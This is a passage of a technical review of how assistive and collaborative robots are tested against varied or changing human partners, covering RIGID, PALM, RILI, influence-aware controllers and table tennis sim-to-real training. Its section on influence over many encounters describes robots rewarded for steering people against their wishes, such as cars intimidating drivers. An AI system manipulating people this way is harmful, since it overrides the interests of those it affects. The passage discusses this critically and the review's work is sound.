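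In all these tests, the new patients had learned to cooperate in the same way as the old ones and differed only in where their itch or patch was. PALM has no safe behaviour to fall back on, so He and colleagues expect it to fail with a patient who works against it.

### Searching for patients who make the robot fail

Setting aside a quarter of the arm tests a difference that the designers chose in advance. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) instead introduces RIGID, a method that searches automatically for differences that matter by training simulated patients to make a finished robot fail.

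Without a limit, such a search finds only absurd patients, like the cook who blocks the serving counter. RIGID therefore penalises the patient for moving unlike the original simulated patient. Let π be the robot's policy, h the original patient and h′ the new one. RIGID looks for the h′ that maximises

−U(π, h′) − λ · D(h′, h),

where D measures how much the movements of the two patients differ. With λ at 0, the new patient does whatever hurts the robot's score most. With a very large λ, it behaves like the original. Intermediate values give patients who look fairly ordinary but still cause trouble.

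The difference D is hard to calculate directly, so RIGID estimates it with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the new patient from the original. The discriminator and the new patient take turns improving. The patient finds movements that lower the robot's score but still pass for the original patient's, and the discriminator learns to detect them. He and colleagues trained the discriminator on 40 encounters between the original patient and the robot, or about ten minutes of simulated behaviour.

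Nobody knows in advance which value of λ separates plausible patients from implausible ones, so the researchers tried many values between 0.00001 and 10, adding more where a small change in λ made the movements suddenly look more natural. For one robot, they trained 54 patients, which took 648 hours of processor time.

Each patient is a point on a graph. The horizontal position is the patient's *naturalness*, the share of its behaviour that the discriminator classes as the original patient's. The vertical position shows how badly the robot did, from 0 to 1. The *natural-adversarial frontier* joins the patients for whom the search found no other patient both more natural and more damaging. The area under this curve measures the robot's vulnerability. For a very robust robot, the curve drops sharply as naturalness increases, because only bizarre movements can make the robot fail.

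The robot in the main experiment had practised with one simulated patient and succeeded with that patient nearly 100% of the time. To keep the task simple, the researchers put the itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm. RIGID still found many patients with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 who made the robot fail. In some of these failures, the robot hit parts of the body it was supposed to avoid, such as the head.

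ROTATE, the method from the previous section that generates difficult but competent partners, requires that some other agent could do well with the partner, while RIGID requires that the patient resemble the original one. A patient who keeps the itchy arm just out of reach would lower any robot's score, and RIGID could count this against the robot as long as the posture looked familiar. RIGID's only protection against patients whom no robot could help is therefore its penalty for patients who don't resemble the original.

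### What the area under the curve measures

He and colleagues compared four ways of training the robot. The first two were standard training and PALM. The third was a population method adapted from Czempin and Gleave's work on defending agents against adversarial opponents. Here the robot practised with three patients that had each learned to cooperate from different random starting values. For the fourth, they took the patients on RIGID's frontier that caused the worst failures, with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8. They then continued training the standard robot, mixing in these patients at a rate of 15%. The success rates in the table are for ordinary simulated patients.

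| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with one patient | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Population-based adversarial training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 1.0 |

In the paper's table, the population method improves on standard training, but PALM has a larger area than standard training and so was worse on both measures in this experiment. The paper's text nevertheless states that the existing robustness methods improve on standard training.

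That need not contradict PALM's earlier results. PALM was designed to recognise itches in new places, and here there were only two places. Its practice patients had itches anywhere on the arms, so it had trained for a harder task than the other robots. The difference of 0.038 may also be partly chance, since two robots from different runs of standard training already had visibly different frontiers, and the search is partly random. The table gives one number per method and doesn't show how much it varies.

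Fine-tuning on the failures gave the clearest improvement, reducing the area by a quarter. The success rate did not fall, probably because most of the practice was still with the original patient. But the practice patients and the test came from the same kind of search, so it is unclear whether the robot also improved with difficult patients from another source.

Ranking robots by area can also mislead, because the area gives unnatural patients as much weight as natural ones. Suppose that robot A fails completely with every patient up to a naturalness of 0.5 and performs perfectly with all others. Its area is 0.5. Robot B's failure score never exceeds 0.4, but it reaches 0.4 even with some perfectly natural patients. Its area is 0.4, so it ranks as more robust, although most users would prefer A. The population method somewhat resembles robot B, since its area is smaller than that of standard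 training but it failed with about one ordinary patient in six. He and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve, not only the area.

### Natural compared with whom?

The argument for RIGID is that a failure with a natural-looking patient matters more than one with a bizarre patient, because it is more likely to happen in use. But in these experiments, "natural" means similar to one simulated patient, which learned to move by collecting reward. The researchers trained four of these patients with different random starting values, and all four moved differently, so a movement that is normal for one might count as unnatural for another.

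The measure can reject realistic movements and accept unrealistic ones. Many real patients have a tremor, but the discriminator would probably reject it because the original patient had none. If the original patient made a movement that no person would make, the discriminator could accept it. It also judges each moment separately, so it can miss a strange sequence of individually ordinary postures.

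He and colleagues tested the frontier with people in virtual reality. Eight novices watched three successful encounters between the robot and the simulated patient, then played the patient themselves, moving in a similar way but in their own style. One of the researchers played a hostile patient who tried to make the robot collide. For both robots, everything the nine people did fell below RIGID's frontier, meaning that RIGID had found patients who were at least as natural and more damaging. The researcher also found that simply extending an arm sent one robot into an unstable spin. That robot had the larger area, as expected.

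The study is good evidence that RIGID finds failures more efficiently than a person trying by hand, but much weaker evidence that the frontier covers everything real patients might do. The novices had just watched the simulated patient and been told to do something similar, and a group of eight may easily include nobody who moves unusually. The comparison of areas involved only two robots, and one of the method's developers played the hostile patient.

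To check the naturalness scores, another 15 people viewed movements of the original simulated patient, then judged whether snapshots from RIGID's patients or from the people in virtual reality, matched for naturalness, were closer to it. They had no strong preference. The discriminator therefore measures resemblance to the simulated patient roughly as people do. But nobody asked the raters whether a person with a motor impairment would move like that, which is what matters for a hospital.

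An earlier study, *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), tested robots that had practised with motionless simulated patients of average build. The robots did well in simulation, which did not reveal how much these patients differed from real people. With real people in virtual reality, robots that were supposed to scratch or wash an arm sometimes failed even to move closer to it, mainly because people's torsos differ in height and people bend at the waist. The researchers then retrained the robots with simulated patients whose torso height varied by 20 centimetres and whose waist joints varied by 10 degrees in either direction.

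The old and new robots did about equally well with simulated patients. With eight able-bodied participants, the new robots did significantly better, and the participants agreed that the new robots had been successful but disagreed that the old ones had. Everyone had practised with a new robot beforehand, which may have slightly improved the new robots' results. No test in the original simulator could have revealed the old robots' problem, because every simulated patient had the same flaw. RIGID has the same difficulty when its definition of naturalness comes from the simulator.

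The failures RIGID finds still show that a robot with a success rate of nearly 100% can hit a patient who moves somewhat differently. Engineers can examine each case and decide whether a real patient might do the same. The area does not estimate how often the robot will fail in a care home. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only as good as the simulated patient, and suggest using recordings of people instead.

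### Simulated patients based on recordings of people

Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) followed that suggestion in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*. They trained a two-armed robot to help people stand up from a chair, or to lift and carry them. Their simulated patient has a full body with 31 degrees of freedom and responds physically to the robot's support. A discriminator again rewards natural movement, but this one compares the patient's movements with recordings of six real people. It also evaluates pairs of successive postures, so it can detect unnatural changes that RIGID's discriminator would miss.

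For the standing task, the six people practised with somebody who held two sticks in place of the robot's arms. The simulated patient received a random code at the start of each encounter, which gave it a particular way of moving. Without the code, it moved naturally but almost identically each time. The code tripled the spread of its joint angles, from 0.030 to 0.091 radians, and its movements stayed just as natural. The researchers also varied the patient's size and reduced the maximum strength of its joints by up to three quarters.

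The robot learned from successful encounters between this patient and a scripted controller that had access to the patient's exact posture. The finished robot had to rely on its cameras. In simulation, it completed 95.7% of attempts to help the patient stand and 74.0% of attempts to lift and carry. When Ban and colleagues stopped the robot partway through 60 lifts that had previously succeeded, the patient never managed to stand, so these patients did need the help.

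In the standing task, the robot succeeded 95.7% of the time after training with a mix of strong and weak patients, 94.0% with only weak ones and 90.3% with only strong ones. It also did well with patients of intermediate strengths it had not practised with. But all the patients were trying to stand up. The researchers deliberately left out encounters in which the patient failed to respond as intended, and they suspect that the robot's failures arose partly because it had seen few examples of recovering from early mistakes.

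Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained a simulated humanoid helper and a recipient together, using recordings of people helping one another. The recipient has weakened joints and cannot easily get up alone. When the researchers trained the recipient first and then froze it, the helper succeeded in 62.4% of attempts to help it up from the floor. Training them together raised this to 74.9%. A recipient has to learn how to accept support, so one that has never experienced any is a poor partner for the helper to practise with.

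The researchers then changed the recipient's body without further training. In a set of caregiving movements on beds and chairs, success fell from 85.8% to 67.8% when the recipient was 50% heavier, and to 73.2% when its hips had half their previous strength. Another version of the helper, which received no extra reward for making firm contact, succeeded 97.7% of the time with the original recipient but only 27.7% with the weaker hips. As with PALM, the system that did best under the training conditions did not do best outside them. These tests did not change the recipient's learned habits, so they don't cover a patient who resists.

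Patients can also differ in how they want the robot to touch them. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the scratching task and added four others, with 630 simulated patients for each. The patients differ in the speed and force they prefer, how much they dislike repeated poking, and whether they have tremors, weakness or a limited range of movement. A training run that takes over eight hours in Assistive Gym takes about 20 minutes in the new simulator, which makes large populations practical.

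In the hardest test, a robot practised with only the five patients who cared most about speed and then met the other 625. It did clearly worse with the new patients, almost entirely because it failed to adapt to their preferences. The loss was much smaller when the robot practised with more patients or when the researchers chose the practice patients at random. As in the cooking game, new partners from a familiar distribution were an easier test than new kinds of partner. But the task has become easier in one important respect, because the simulator gives the robot the itch's location.

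### Tests with real people

In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of unexpected movement. They used AI models to build simulated care scenes from written descriptions, then trained a real robot on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different bodies. The simulated patients never moved. The robot then scratched the forearms of 12 people aged 18 to 35, making three passes from elbow to wrist, so it did not have to locate an itch. In some trials, the participants moved their arm once during the second pass, as far as they liked.

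| Condition | Targets reached in simulation | Targets reached on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Arm kept still | 92% | 79% |
| Arm moved once | 92% | 63% |

The movement made no difference to the robot's average score in simulation, but lowered its score by 16 percentage points with real people. The simulated test was easier because the arm moved by only 2 to 3 centimetres and a target counted as reached if the tool passed within 2 centimetres of it, so a robot that ignored the movement could still have come close enough to many targets. On real arms, the tool had to touch the marker, and people could move further. Wang and colleagues expect practising with moving patients would help, and their simulator already supports this.

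The standing robot has had a much smaller test. Ban and colleagues first tried it on a manikin, but its arms did not reliably rise high enough to give support. They then trained it further on five real demonstrations, which lasted less than six and a half minutes in total, and had it help one able-bodied person to stand. The robot moved at reduced speed while an operator watched with an emergency stop. Ban and colleagues describe this as initial evidence and give no success rate.

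These tests are small partly out of caution. *Physical Twins* (2026) describes safety concerns as a major obstacle to human trials and proposes a physical dummy whose joints stop where a patient's would. A robot can bump against these limits and learn from them without hurting anybody. The contact is real, but the dummy's designers still have to decide how a patient would react to it.

People with paralysis took part in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which used a mobile robot in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. They said how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce its actions. Their answers can help designers choose realistic preferences for simulated patients. However, the robot only drove itself, while a person controlled its arm remotely, and the researchers left out feeding and direct handovers. The study did not test how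 a trained robot responds when a patient's arm jerks during contact, and none of the other studies reports such a test with people who have motor impairments.

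## Partners who change their strategy in response to the robot

Fictitious Co-Play, PopGen and PALM all train an agent with partners whose policies stay fixed. Such a partner can react to the agent during a game but, unlike a person, doesn't remember it in the next one. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an autonomous car that brakes to slow the driver behind it. The first time, the driver brakes too. If there was no visible reason to brake, the driver goes around the car at the next encounter, and the car's learned behaviour no longer works.

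In symbols, the partner follows a strategy z_i throughout round i, then changes it according to an *update rule* f:

z_{i+1} = f(z_i, τ_i),

where τ_i is the robot's record of the round: its own states, actions and rewards. The robot's actions are part of τ_i, so they affect the strategy it will face next. The robot can observe neither z nor f. A behavioural bound for such partners therefore has to cover the ways they change as well as the ways they act.

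### Learning one partner's update rule

Xie and colleagues' method is called Learning and Influencing Latent Intent, or LILI. After each round, an encoder condenses τ_i into an embedding of eight numbers, which serves as a prediction of the partner's next strategy. Nobody can label the true strategies, so a decoder has to use the embedding to predict the robot's movements and rewards in the next round. If it succeeds, the embedding must contain something useful about the partner. The policy receives the embedding too, and reinforcement learning maximises

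E[ Σ_i γ^i Σ_t R(s_t, z_i) ],

where γ is slightly below 1, so that rewards in later rounds count almost as much as rewards now. The robot has no separate incentive to influence the partner. It does so when this leads to better rounds later.

In one simulated game, the robot chases a target that hides on a circle. If the robot finishes a round inside the circle, the target moves a little clockwise, and if it finishes outside, the target moves anticlockwise. The robot starts off-centre, so some hiding places are closer than others. A version of LILI that considered only the current round reached the target accurately but let it wander around the circle. The full version alternated between stopping short inside the circle and overshooting it, which kept the target near the robot's starting point.

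The researchers then trained a robot arm to block shots in air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from the last block. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm used here without a model of the opponent. Blocks on the left earned a bonus, and LILI drew 41% of shots there. Without the long-term objective, the shots went equally often to the left, middle and right.

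One expert human also took 40 shots at each of two robots, using the same rule of aiming away from where the robot last blocked. The robot with the short-sighted version of LILI blocked 29 shots, and the SAC robot blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full version with people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when people shot imperfectly.

In *stable influencing of latent intent* (SILI), the robot tries to make the partner settle down. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, argue that a robot can learn a good response more easily if the partner's strategy stops changing. They combine the task reward with a penalty for change:

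R_total = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(z_i, z_{i−1}),

where d is the distance between successive embeddings and β sets the weight of stability. In a version of the circle game where the target stays put whenever the robot finishes outside, SILI learned to finish outside. It did well in seven simulated tasks, but Wang and colleagues left tests with people to later work. They also point out that some partners cannot be stabilised, because nothing the robot does will make them keep the same strategy.

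### Partners with different update rules

LILI and SILI assume that every partner changes in the same way. A method called Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, or RILI, drops this assumption. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, introduced it, and Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, developed it further. In the later version, the robot does the following after each round:

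1. A strategy encoder reads τ_i and produces z_i, an embedding of what the partner just did.
2. A second encoder reads the last four strategy embeddings and produces p, an embedding of the partner's update rule.
3. A predictor combines p, z_i and τ_i into a forecast of the next strategy, and an estimate of how uncertain the forecast is.
4. The policy uses the forecast, p and the uncertainty throughout the next round.

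The training target is again the robot's own reward. Let r_i be the list of rewards in round i, ξ_i the robot's states and actions, and ẑ_{i+1} the forecast. The encoders, predictor and decoder learn to minimise

‖ r_i − decoder(ξ_i, z_i) ‖ + ‖ r_{i+1} − decoder(ξ_{i+1}, ẑ_{i+1}) ‖ + KL,

where the KL term keeps the embeddings close to a standard normal distribution, as in GAMMA. Meanwhile, soft actor-critic trains the policy to maximise reward over many rounds.

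Suppose the robot starts halfway between the centre of the circle and the top. Partner A follows the rule described above, and partner B always moves one step clockwise. The table shows three rounds with partner A.

| Round | Partner's hiding place | Robot finishes | Partner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The top | Just outside the circle | One step anticlockwise |
| 2 | One step anticlockwise from the top | Just inside | One step clockwise |
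| 3 | The top | Just outside | One step anticlockwise |

The reward is minus the distance to the partner, so the robot can tell from the rewards along its path in round 2 that the partner has moved anticlockwise, which rules out partner B. If the robot had finished inside the circle in round 1, both partners would have moved clockwise and it could not have told them apart. By alternating, the robot keeps partner A near the top, which is about half a radius from the robot's start, whereas the bottom is one and a half radii away. Alternating achieves nothing with partner B, so the robot can only predict the next hiding place and go there.

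Unlike PALM, RILI needs rewards to keep learning with a new partner. The robot can't see its partner in this game, so something else has to measure the distance between them to provide those rewards.

### Simulated partners who change their rules

Parekh and Losey tested RILI on the circle task, on overtaking a driver who changes lanes, and on reaching for an object the partner has in mind. The partners had four or five possible update rules and a 1% chance of switching rules after each round. RILI learned to do about as well as an agent that was told the partner's strategy. LILI and SILI did little better than SAC.

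The researchers also created a continuous range of partners, each moving around the circle by its own constant step. After 30,000 rounds with about 300 of them, RILI again matched the fully informed agent, and with its networks frozen, it still did well with the first five partners it had met. These partners did not respond to the robot, so the test measured how well RILI could predict and remember them, but not whether it could influence them.

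For an out-of-distribution test, the researchers asked people online how they would evade the robot and turned the answers into four new rules, such as jumping to the point opposite the robot. All the methods did worse at first. RILI recovered almost completely, while LILI and SILI fell back to the level of SAC. But the methods were given 1,000 further rounds of learning, far more than most people would tolerate from a robot that was performing badly.

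Partners who changed rules more often were harder to predict. RILI came close to the informed agent when the chance of a switch was 1% or 5%, and fell further behind at 20%, though it stayed ahead of the other methods. Its window of four rounds probably explains part of this decline. The three changes in strategy it can observe and the one it has to predict all follow the same rule 97% of the time at a 1% switching rate, but only 51% of the time at 20%. Xie and colleagues found that LILI could tolerate considerable noise, but their noisy partner had a single underlying rule.

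### A bound on the average cost over a population

Parekh and Losey also ask how well the robot will do with new partners, given its results with N partners from the same population. They adapt a result from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds a learned system's error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C_pop ≤ C_seen + √( [ KL(Q, Q₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / (2N) ).

| Term | Meaning |
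|---|---|
| C_pop | the expected cost of a round with a partner drawn at random from the population |
| C_seen | the average cost measured with the N observed partners |
| N | the number of observed partners, each with their own update rule |
| δ | the accepted risk that the bound is wrong because the N partners were an unlucky sample |
| Q | the robot's learned distribution over embeddings of strategy and update rule, given recent rounds |
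| Q₀ | the standard normal distribution that it started from |
| KL(Q, Q₀) | how far Q has moved from Q₀ |

Cost is the negative of the reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The margin shrinks slowly as the number of partners, N, grows. With δ at 0.05, it is at least 0.49 for 10 partners, 0.26 for 40 and 0.06 for 1,000, even if the KL term is zero.

The bound applies only if the robot's weights stay fixed and the new users come from the same population as the observed ones. It does not cover a robot that practised with students and is then used in a care home, or one that keeps learning, as RILI did in the out-of-distribution test.

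Even within the population, the bound limits only the average cost, so it guarantees nothing about how well the robot will work with one unusual user. The robot could fail completely with a few users, and the bound can at most rule out a large number of such failures. If C_seen is 0.1 and the margin is 0.26, up to 40% of users could still have a cost of 0.9 or more.

The derivation also has a gap. In PAC-Bayes theory, the KL term must cover everything the system has fitted to the observed cases. RILI fits its encoders and policy to the N partners, but the KL term covers only the embeddings these networks produce. It would be safer to freeze the robot and measure its cost with N new partners. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ), or 0.19 for 40 partners, without any KL term.

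In simulation, Parekh and Losey trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners and tested each version with 1,000 more from the same distribution. The measured cost always stayed below the bound. This is encouraging, but the margin was wide, and a bound that loose is easy to satisfy.

### RILI with real people

Parekh and colleagues tested the first version of RILI with people, and Parekh and Losey tested the later one in two further studies.

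| Task | People | Practice beforehand | Rounds per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes four blocks across a table and the person stacks them | 18 | Four simulated update rules | 35 with either RILI or SILI | RILI earned more over the last five rounds |
| Tag on a computer screen | 22 | None | About 680 with each of RILI and LILI | RILI caught people 37% more often |
| The robot tries to choose the same block for its tower as the person | 11 | 10,000 rounds with simulated people | 30 with each of RILI and LILI | RILI matched more blocks with 10 of the 11 people |

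In the first study, the robot's goal was to get a person to build a particular tower, and it could influence the order of the blocks by pushing some closer to the person. The researchers told people how to build, for example from the top down. One group of six built from the ends in, a strategy the robot had never practised with, and RILI learned to work with them too. To adapt quickly, it kept its policy fixed, updated only its model of the partner, and chose among movements it had already learned. SILI often left all the blocks at a similar distance, so people built more or less random towers.

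The game of tag was the circle game with people as the hidden partners. They chose how to evade the robot, but the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle because early participants had all jumped to the opposite side. The robot kept learning from one person to the next without being told when the person changed. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half of the circle, near the robot's starting point, significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is the best evidence that RILI influenced people who could choose their own strategies.

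In the last study, LILI chose the middle of five blocks 87% of the time, although its human partners chose it only 34% of the time. The middle is a safe guess because it is never very far from the right block. RILI spread its choices much as people did. The exception among the 11 participants had used a familiar pattern with LILI and a new one with RILI.

The published significance levels are too optimistic. The test statistics in the second and third studies are too large to come from 22 and 11 paired results respectively, so the researchers evidently treated rounds by the same person as independent. Ten successes out of 11 are still fairly good evidence, since a result this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good. The tag result is weaker than it looks because it compares only one continuous training run of each method. The researchers asked people in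 the last study to keep to one pattern throughout, so the study shows adaptation to different people but not to a person who changes strategy.

### Changes within a round

LILI and RILI keep their estimate of the partner's strategy fixed during each round, so if a person reaches for the red block and then changes their mind, the robot cannot revise the estimate until the next round. Mon-Williams, Stouraitis and Vijayakumar (2023) point out in *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* that such methods may struggle with behaviour that varies within a round and with long-term patterns. They also note that the learned policies can be too brittle for noisy interactions with people.

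Their alternative, BeTrans, uses a small version of the language model GPT-2 to read the last 25 time steps and update the estimate at every step. They tested it in a simulated game where a robot and a person pass a ball back and forth, and the robot has to predict where the person will aim. When the aim stayed constant during a game, BeTrans and two versions of LILI all learned to play optimally, and BeTrans learned fastest. BeTrans still learned to play optimally when the aim changed during the game, and did better than the others. Its lead was also larger when the person's behaviour depended on the previous ten games.

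This is good evidence that a robot should update its estimate within a round, but only in a favourable setting, because the simulated people's behaviour followed entirely from recent history and could be predicted perfectly. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not include RILI itself in the comparison and left tests with people to future work. BeTrans also worked despite noise in the robot's observations of the ball, but that is a different problem from the imperfect human shots that made LILI fail in air hockey.

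Newer methods also try to revise their estimates quickly. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer that learns from the games played so far. In Coordination Ring, the researchers suddenly replaced a simulated partner with one with different habits, such as avoiding plates. The agent recovered within six games, taking 3.67 on average. That is quick compared with 1,000 rounds, but when a person changes their mind during a game, the agent needs to respond within seconds.

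*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot guide that recognises when a pedestrian has switched destinations. It leads the person towards junctions where their choice of direction will help reveal where they are going, while staying on good routes to the most probable destination. The method requires a complete list of possible goals, so its assumed limits of behaviour allow people to switch only between goals on that list.

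The most direct test with people uses a modified version of the cooking game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups recorded play into types of strategy and trains an agent to respond to each. During a game, the agent estimates the partner's type with a *fixed-share* algorithm, which lowers the weight of types that predict the partner badly but always returns a small share of the total weight to every type. For example, if 4% is shared equally among four types, no type falls below 1%. The agent can therefore revise its estimate quickly, even after a long run of consistent behaviour. In an online study with unfamiliar people, the agent did better than existing methods.

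### Influence over many encounters

RILI allows a partner's update rule to change but treats the change as random, although the robot may cause it. A driver who has let an autonomous car merge several times may speed up to block it the next time. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) showed that robots using a common game-theoretic method lose their influence as people learn to anticipate them. Robots that were deliberately harder to anticipate kept more of their influence.

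*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) models how the robot's behaviour changes the person's future responses as well as the current one. Eleven people interacted with a drone and 20 drove a simulated car beside an autonomous one. Over more than 25 encounters, robots using this framework kept their influence better than robots using earlier methods.

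A robot rewarded for influencing people may steer them against their wishes. In Parekh and colleagues' study, nobody told the participants which tower the robot was rewarded for, and its reward did not depend on whether they liked the result. That is harmless with coloured blocks, but the same objective could teach a car to intimidate other drivers. Sagheb and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people may make them drive more aggressively. They argue that robots influence people whether or not anybody plans it, so designers should model and regulate that influence. This is a good reason to measure influence, but they count only changes that increase the robot's reward, and those changes may not be good for the person.

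Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, offer a more specific remedy. They found that unpredictable driving reduced people's trust and narrowed safety margins. Their controller estimates whether a driver considers the car assertive or easy to exploit, and plans its movements to minimise

β · C_influence + (1 − β) · C_trust,

subject to a strict limit on poor task performance. With β at 1 it considers only influence, and with β at 0 only trust. In a study of repeated lane merging, it performed about as well as controllers that relied on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more. However, the trust term rewards transparent behaviour, and a driver can find a car perfectly predictable and still not want to give way to it. Designers can also restrict influence with safety constraints, but a safe manoeuvre may be unwelcome too.

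## Table tennis rallies: correcting the assumed human from real play

A table tennis player's next shot depends on where and how fast the last ball arrived. To simulate people's shots, engineers therefore need recordings of people playing with the robot, but they can't make these until the robot can play. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, get around this by starting with a crude model of the player and correcting it from real rallies. They revise the behavioural bound itself between rounds of training, whereas RILI and similar methods update the robot's estimate of its partner during use.

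A person and a robot arm on rails cooperate to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. In simulation, the robot practises one ball at a time and earns a reward for returning it. If it learns to return every practice ball, it can rally indefinitely, as long as those balls cover the ones people really hit.

### A player described by sixteen numbers

The model of the person is a set of ranges for the incoming ball. Twelve numbers give the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity in three dimensions, and four more limit where it bounces on the robot's side. The simulator draws each starting value uniformly and independently from its range. The model leaves out spin, and each ball is unrelated to the one before.

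The training loop works as follows:

1. A player hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. The researchers fit the first model to these shots.
2. The robot learns in simulation to return balls drawn from the model.
3. The robot plays with the same person and keeps learning for about two hours.
4. The researchers add the person's new shots to the recordings, refit the model and return to step 2.

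The researchers did three rounds of simulation and real play. They trained the policies with an evolutionary method, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. They had also tried PPO, but only the evolutionary method produced policies that worked well on the real robot.

Refitting widened the model's ranges considerably. In the first recordings, one player hit every ball upwards from a strip only 17 centimetres wide, partly because the researchers had asked for lobs from one side of the table. In rallies, the player had to go where the robot sent the ball. The strip widened to 119 centimetres after the first round of play and 144 after the second. The highest sideways speed rose from 0.68 to 2.30 and then 2.68 metres per second, and the ranges now included balls hit downwards.

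The second refit changed the models less than the first, which the researchers took as a sign that three rounds were enough. This is only a rough check, because the recordings accumulate. Once a range includes a player's most extreme shots, it will tend to stay the same whether or not the robot has learned to return them.

### Rallies with five people

Five non-professional players each trained their own robots, which took about 20 hours per person. Four of them were authors of the paper. The researchers classed two players as beginners, two as intermediate and one as advanced, based on the length of their rallies. They compared three versions of the robot:

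| Version | Model used in simulation | Practice with the real player | Rally length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Refitted after each of the first two rounds of play | Three rounds | 22 hits on average, 150 at best |
| Single pass | The first, crude model | The same total amount | The full loop's rallies were about 70% longer for beginners and 175% longer for intermediates, but much shorter for the advanced player |
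| Late model | The model from the loop's last refit, used from the start | 35% of that amount | About the same as the full loop for beginners and intermediates |

Rally length counts hits by both sides. The players did not know which version they were facing, so the comparison is fairer. The averages are probably slightly high, because the researchers reported the 50 longest of 60 rallies for each version.

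Across all five players, rallies with the full loop were only about 9% longer than with the single pass, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the advanced player, the difference was large and significant, but the researchers singled out this player because this player's result was so different. They trained each version only once per player, so they could not tell how much of the exception was due to chance.

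They suspect speed and spin were the cause. The robot returned the ball fast with topspin, the advanced player hit it back even faster, and the robot then hit it past the end of the table. If they are right, a weakness of the loop is that the robot's play can provoke shots that its model of the person can't represent. Refitting the ranges would not help, since none of the sixteen numbers describes spin.

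The late-model version matched the full loop for four of the five players with about a third of the real practice, so the better model mattered more than the repeated returns to simulation. The researchers would not have needed the loop if they had started with that model, but they had to play with a working robot to get the model.

Each robot also played with two people who had not trained it. The full-loop robots kept about 70% of their performance on average, and the single-pass robots about 30%. Even the advanced player's robot did better with others after the full loop. Abeyruwan and colleagues think the wider range of practice balls helped. The late-model robots also did better with new players than the single-pass ones.

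This is encouraging, but the new players came from the same group of five. All had followed the same instructions to cooperate and to aim for one side of the table, and most had helped develop the system. The experiment does not show how well the robots would play with a stranger who smashes the ball.

### What happens when the range is too wide

To find out how much the ranges matter, the researchers also wrote three sets of ranges by hand. The narrow set imitates a ball-throwing machine, and in the medium set, balls come to the robot's forehand at limited speeds. The table gives some of the ranges.

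| Property of the ball | Wide | Medium | Narrow | Fitted to real play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the robot (m/s) | 2 to 35 | 3.5 to 8.5 | 5.0 to 9.4 | 2.96 to 7.35 |
| Vertical speed (m/s) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 2 | −1.2 to 1.5 | −1.72 to 2.72 |
| Highest sideways speed (m/s) | 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.45 |
| Width of the area it comes from (cm) | 152 | 115 | 40 | 164 |
| Width of the area where it bounces (cm) | 152 | 90 | 44 | 137 |

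One person tested the resulting robots before they had any further training on the real table. The wide version did about 40% worse than the one trained on the fitted model. The medium version did about as well as the fitted one, which the researchers attribute to the large overlap between the two models. They plot the narrow version's result but don't discuss it. They observed that a robot with a low score at this stage needed much more practice with a person to catch up.

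The 40% loss is a real cost, but it doesn't measure the cost of preparing for a wider variety of people. The wide version covered hardly any more of the table than the fitted one. It differed mainly in speed, and included many balls that an amateur would never hit. Even in elite play, ball speeds are in the region of 20 metres per second, according to Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*. If the simulator draws speeds evenly between 2 and 35, almost half of the balls are faster than that, and only about 13% fall within the fitted range. (The condition that the ball must bounce on the table changes these shares somewhat.)

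Drawing each of a ball's values independently makes matters worse, because the simulator then produces unlikely combinations. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a very fast ball that is also climbing steeply. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found it much more effective to start practice from real recorded balls with small random changes. The robot then does not train on unrealistic shots, and a network of the same size returns more balls. Abeyruwan and colleagues' network had only 976 adjustable weights, so a larger one might have lost less from the wide ranges.

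The test also had only one tester, a cooperative player, so it did not measure whether a wide bound helps with people who hit hard. A robot that has practised with very fast balls might do better with them. Preparing for difficult people can have other drawbacks. The adversarially trained caregiving robot failed ordinary patients, and a robot can lose time when it treats people as adversaries.

The medium version did well, which suggests that designers can sometimes choose suitable ranges without fitting them to anyone, although experience from real rallies may have helped these designers.

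### Planning for people who make mistakes

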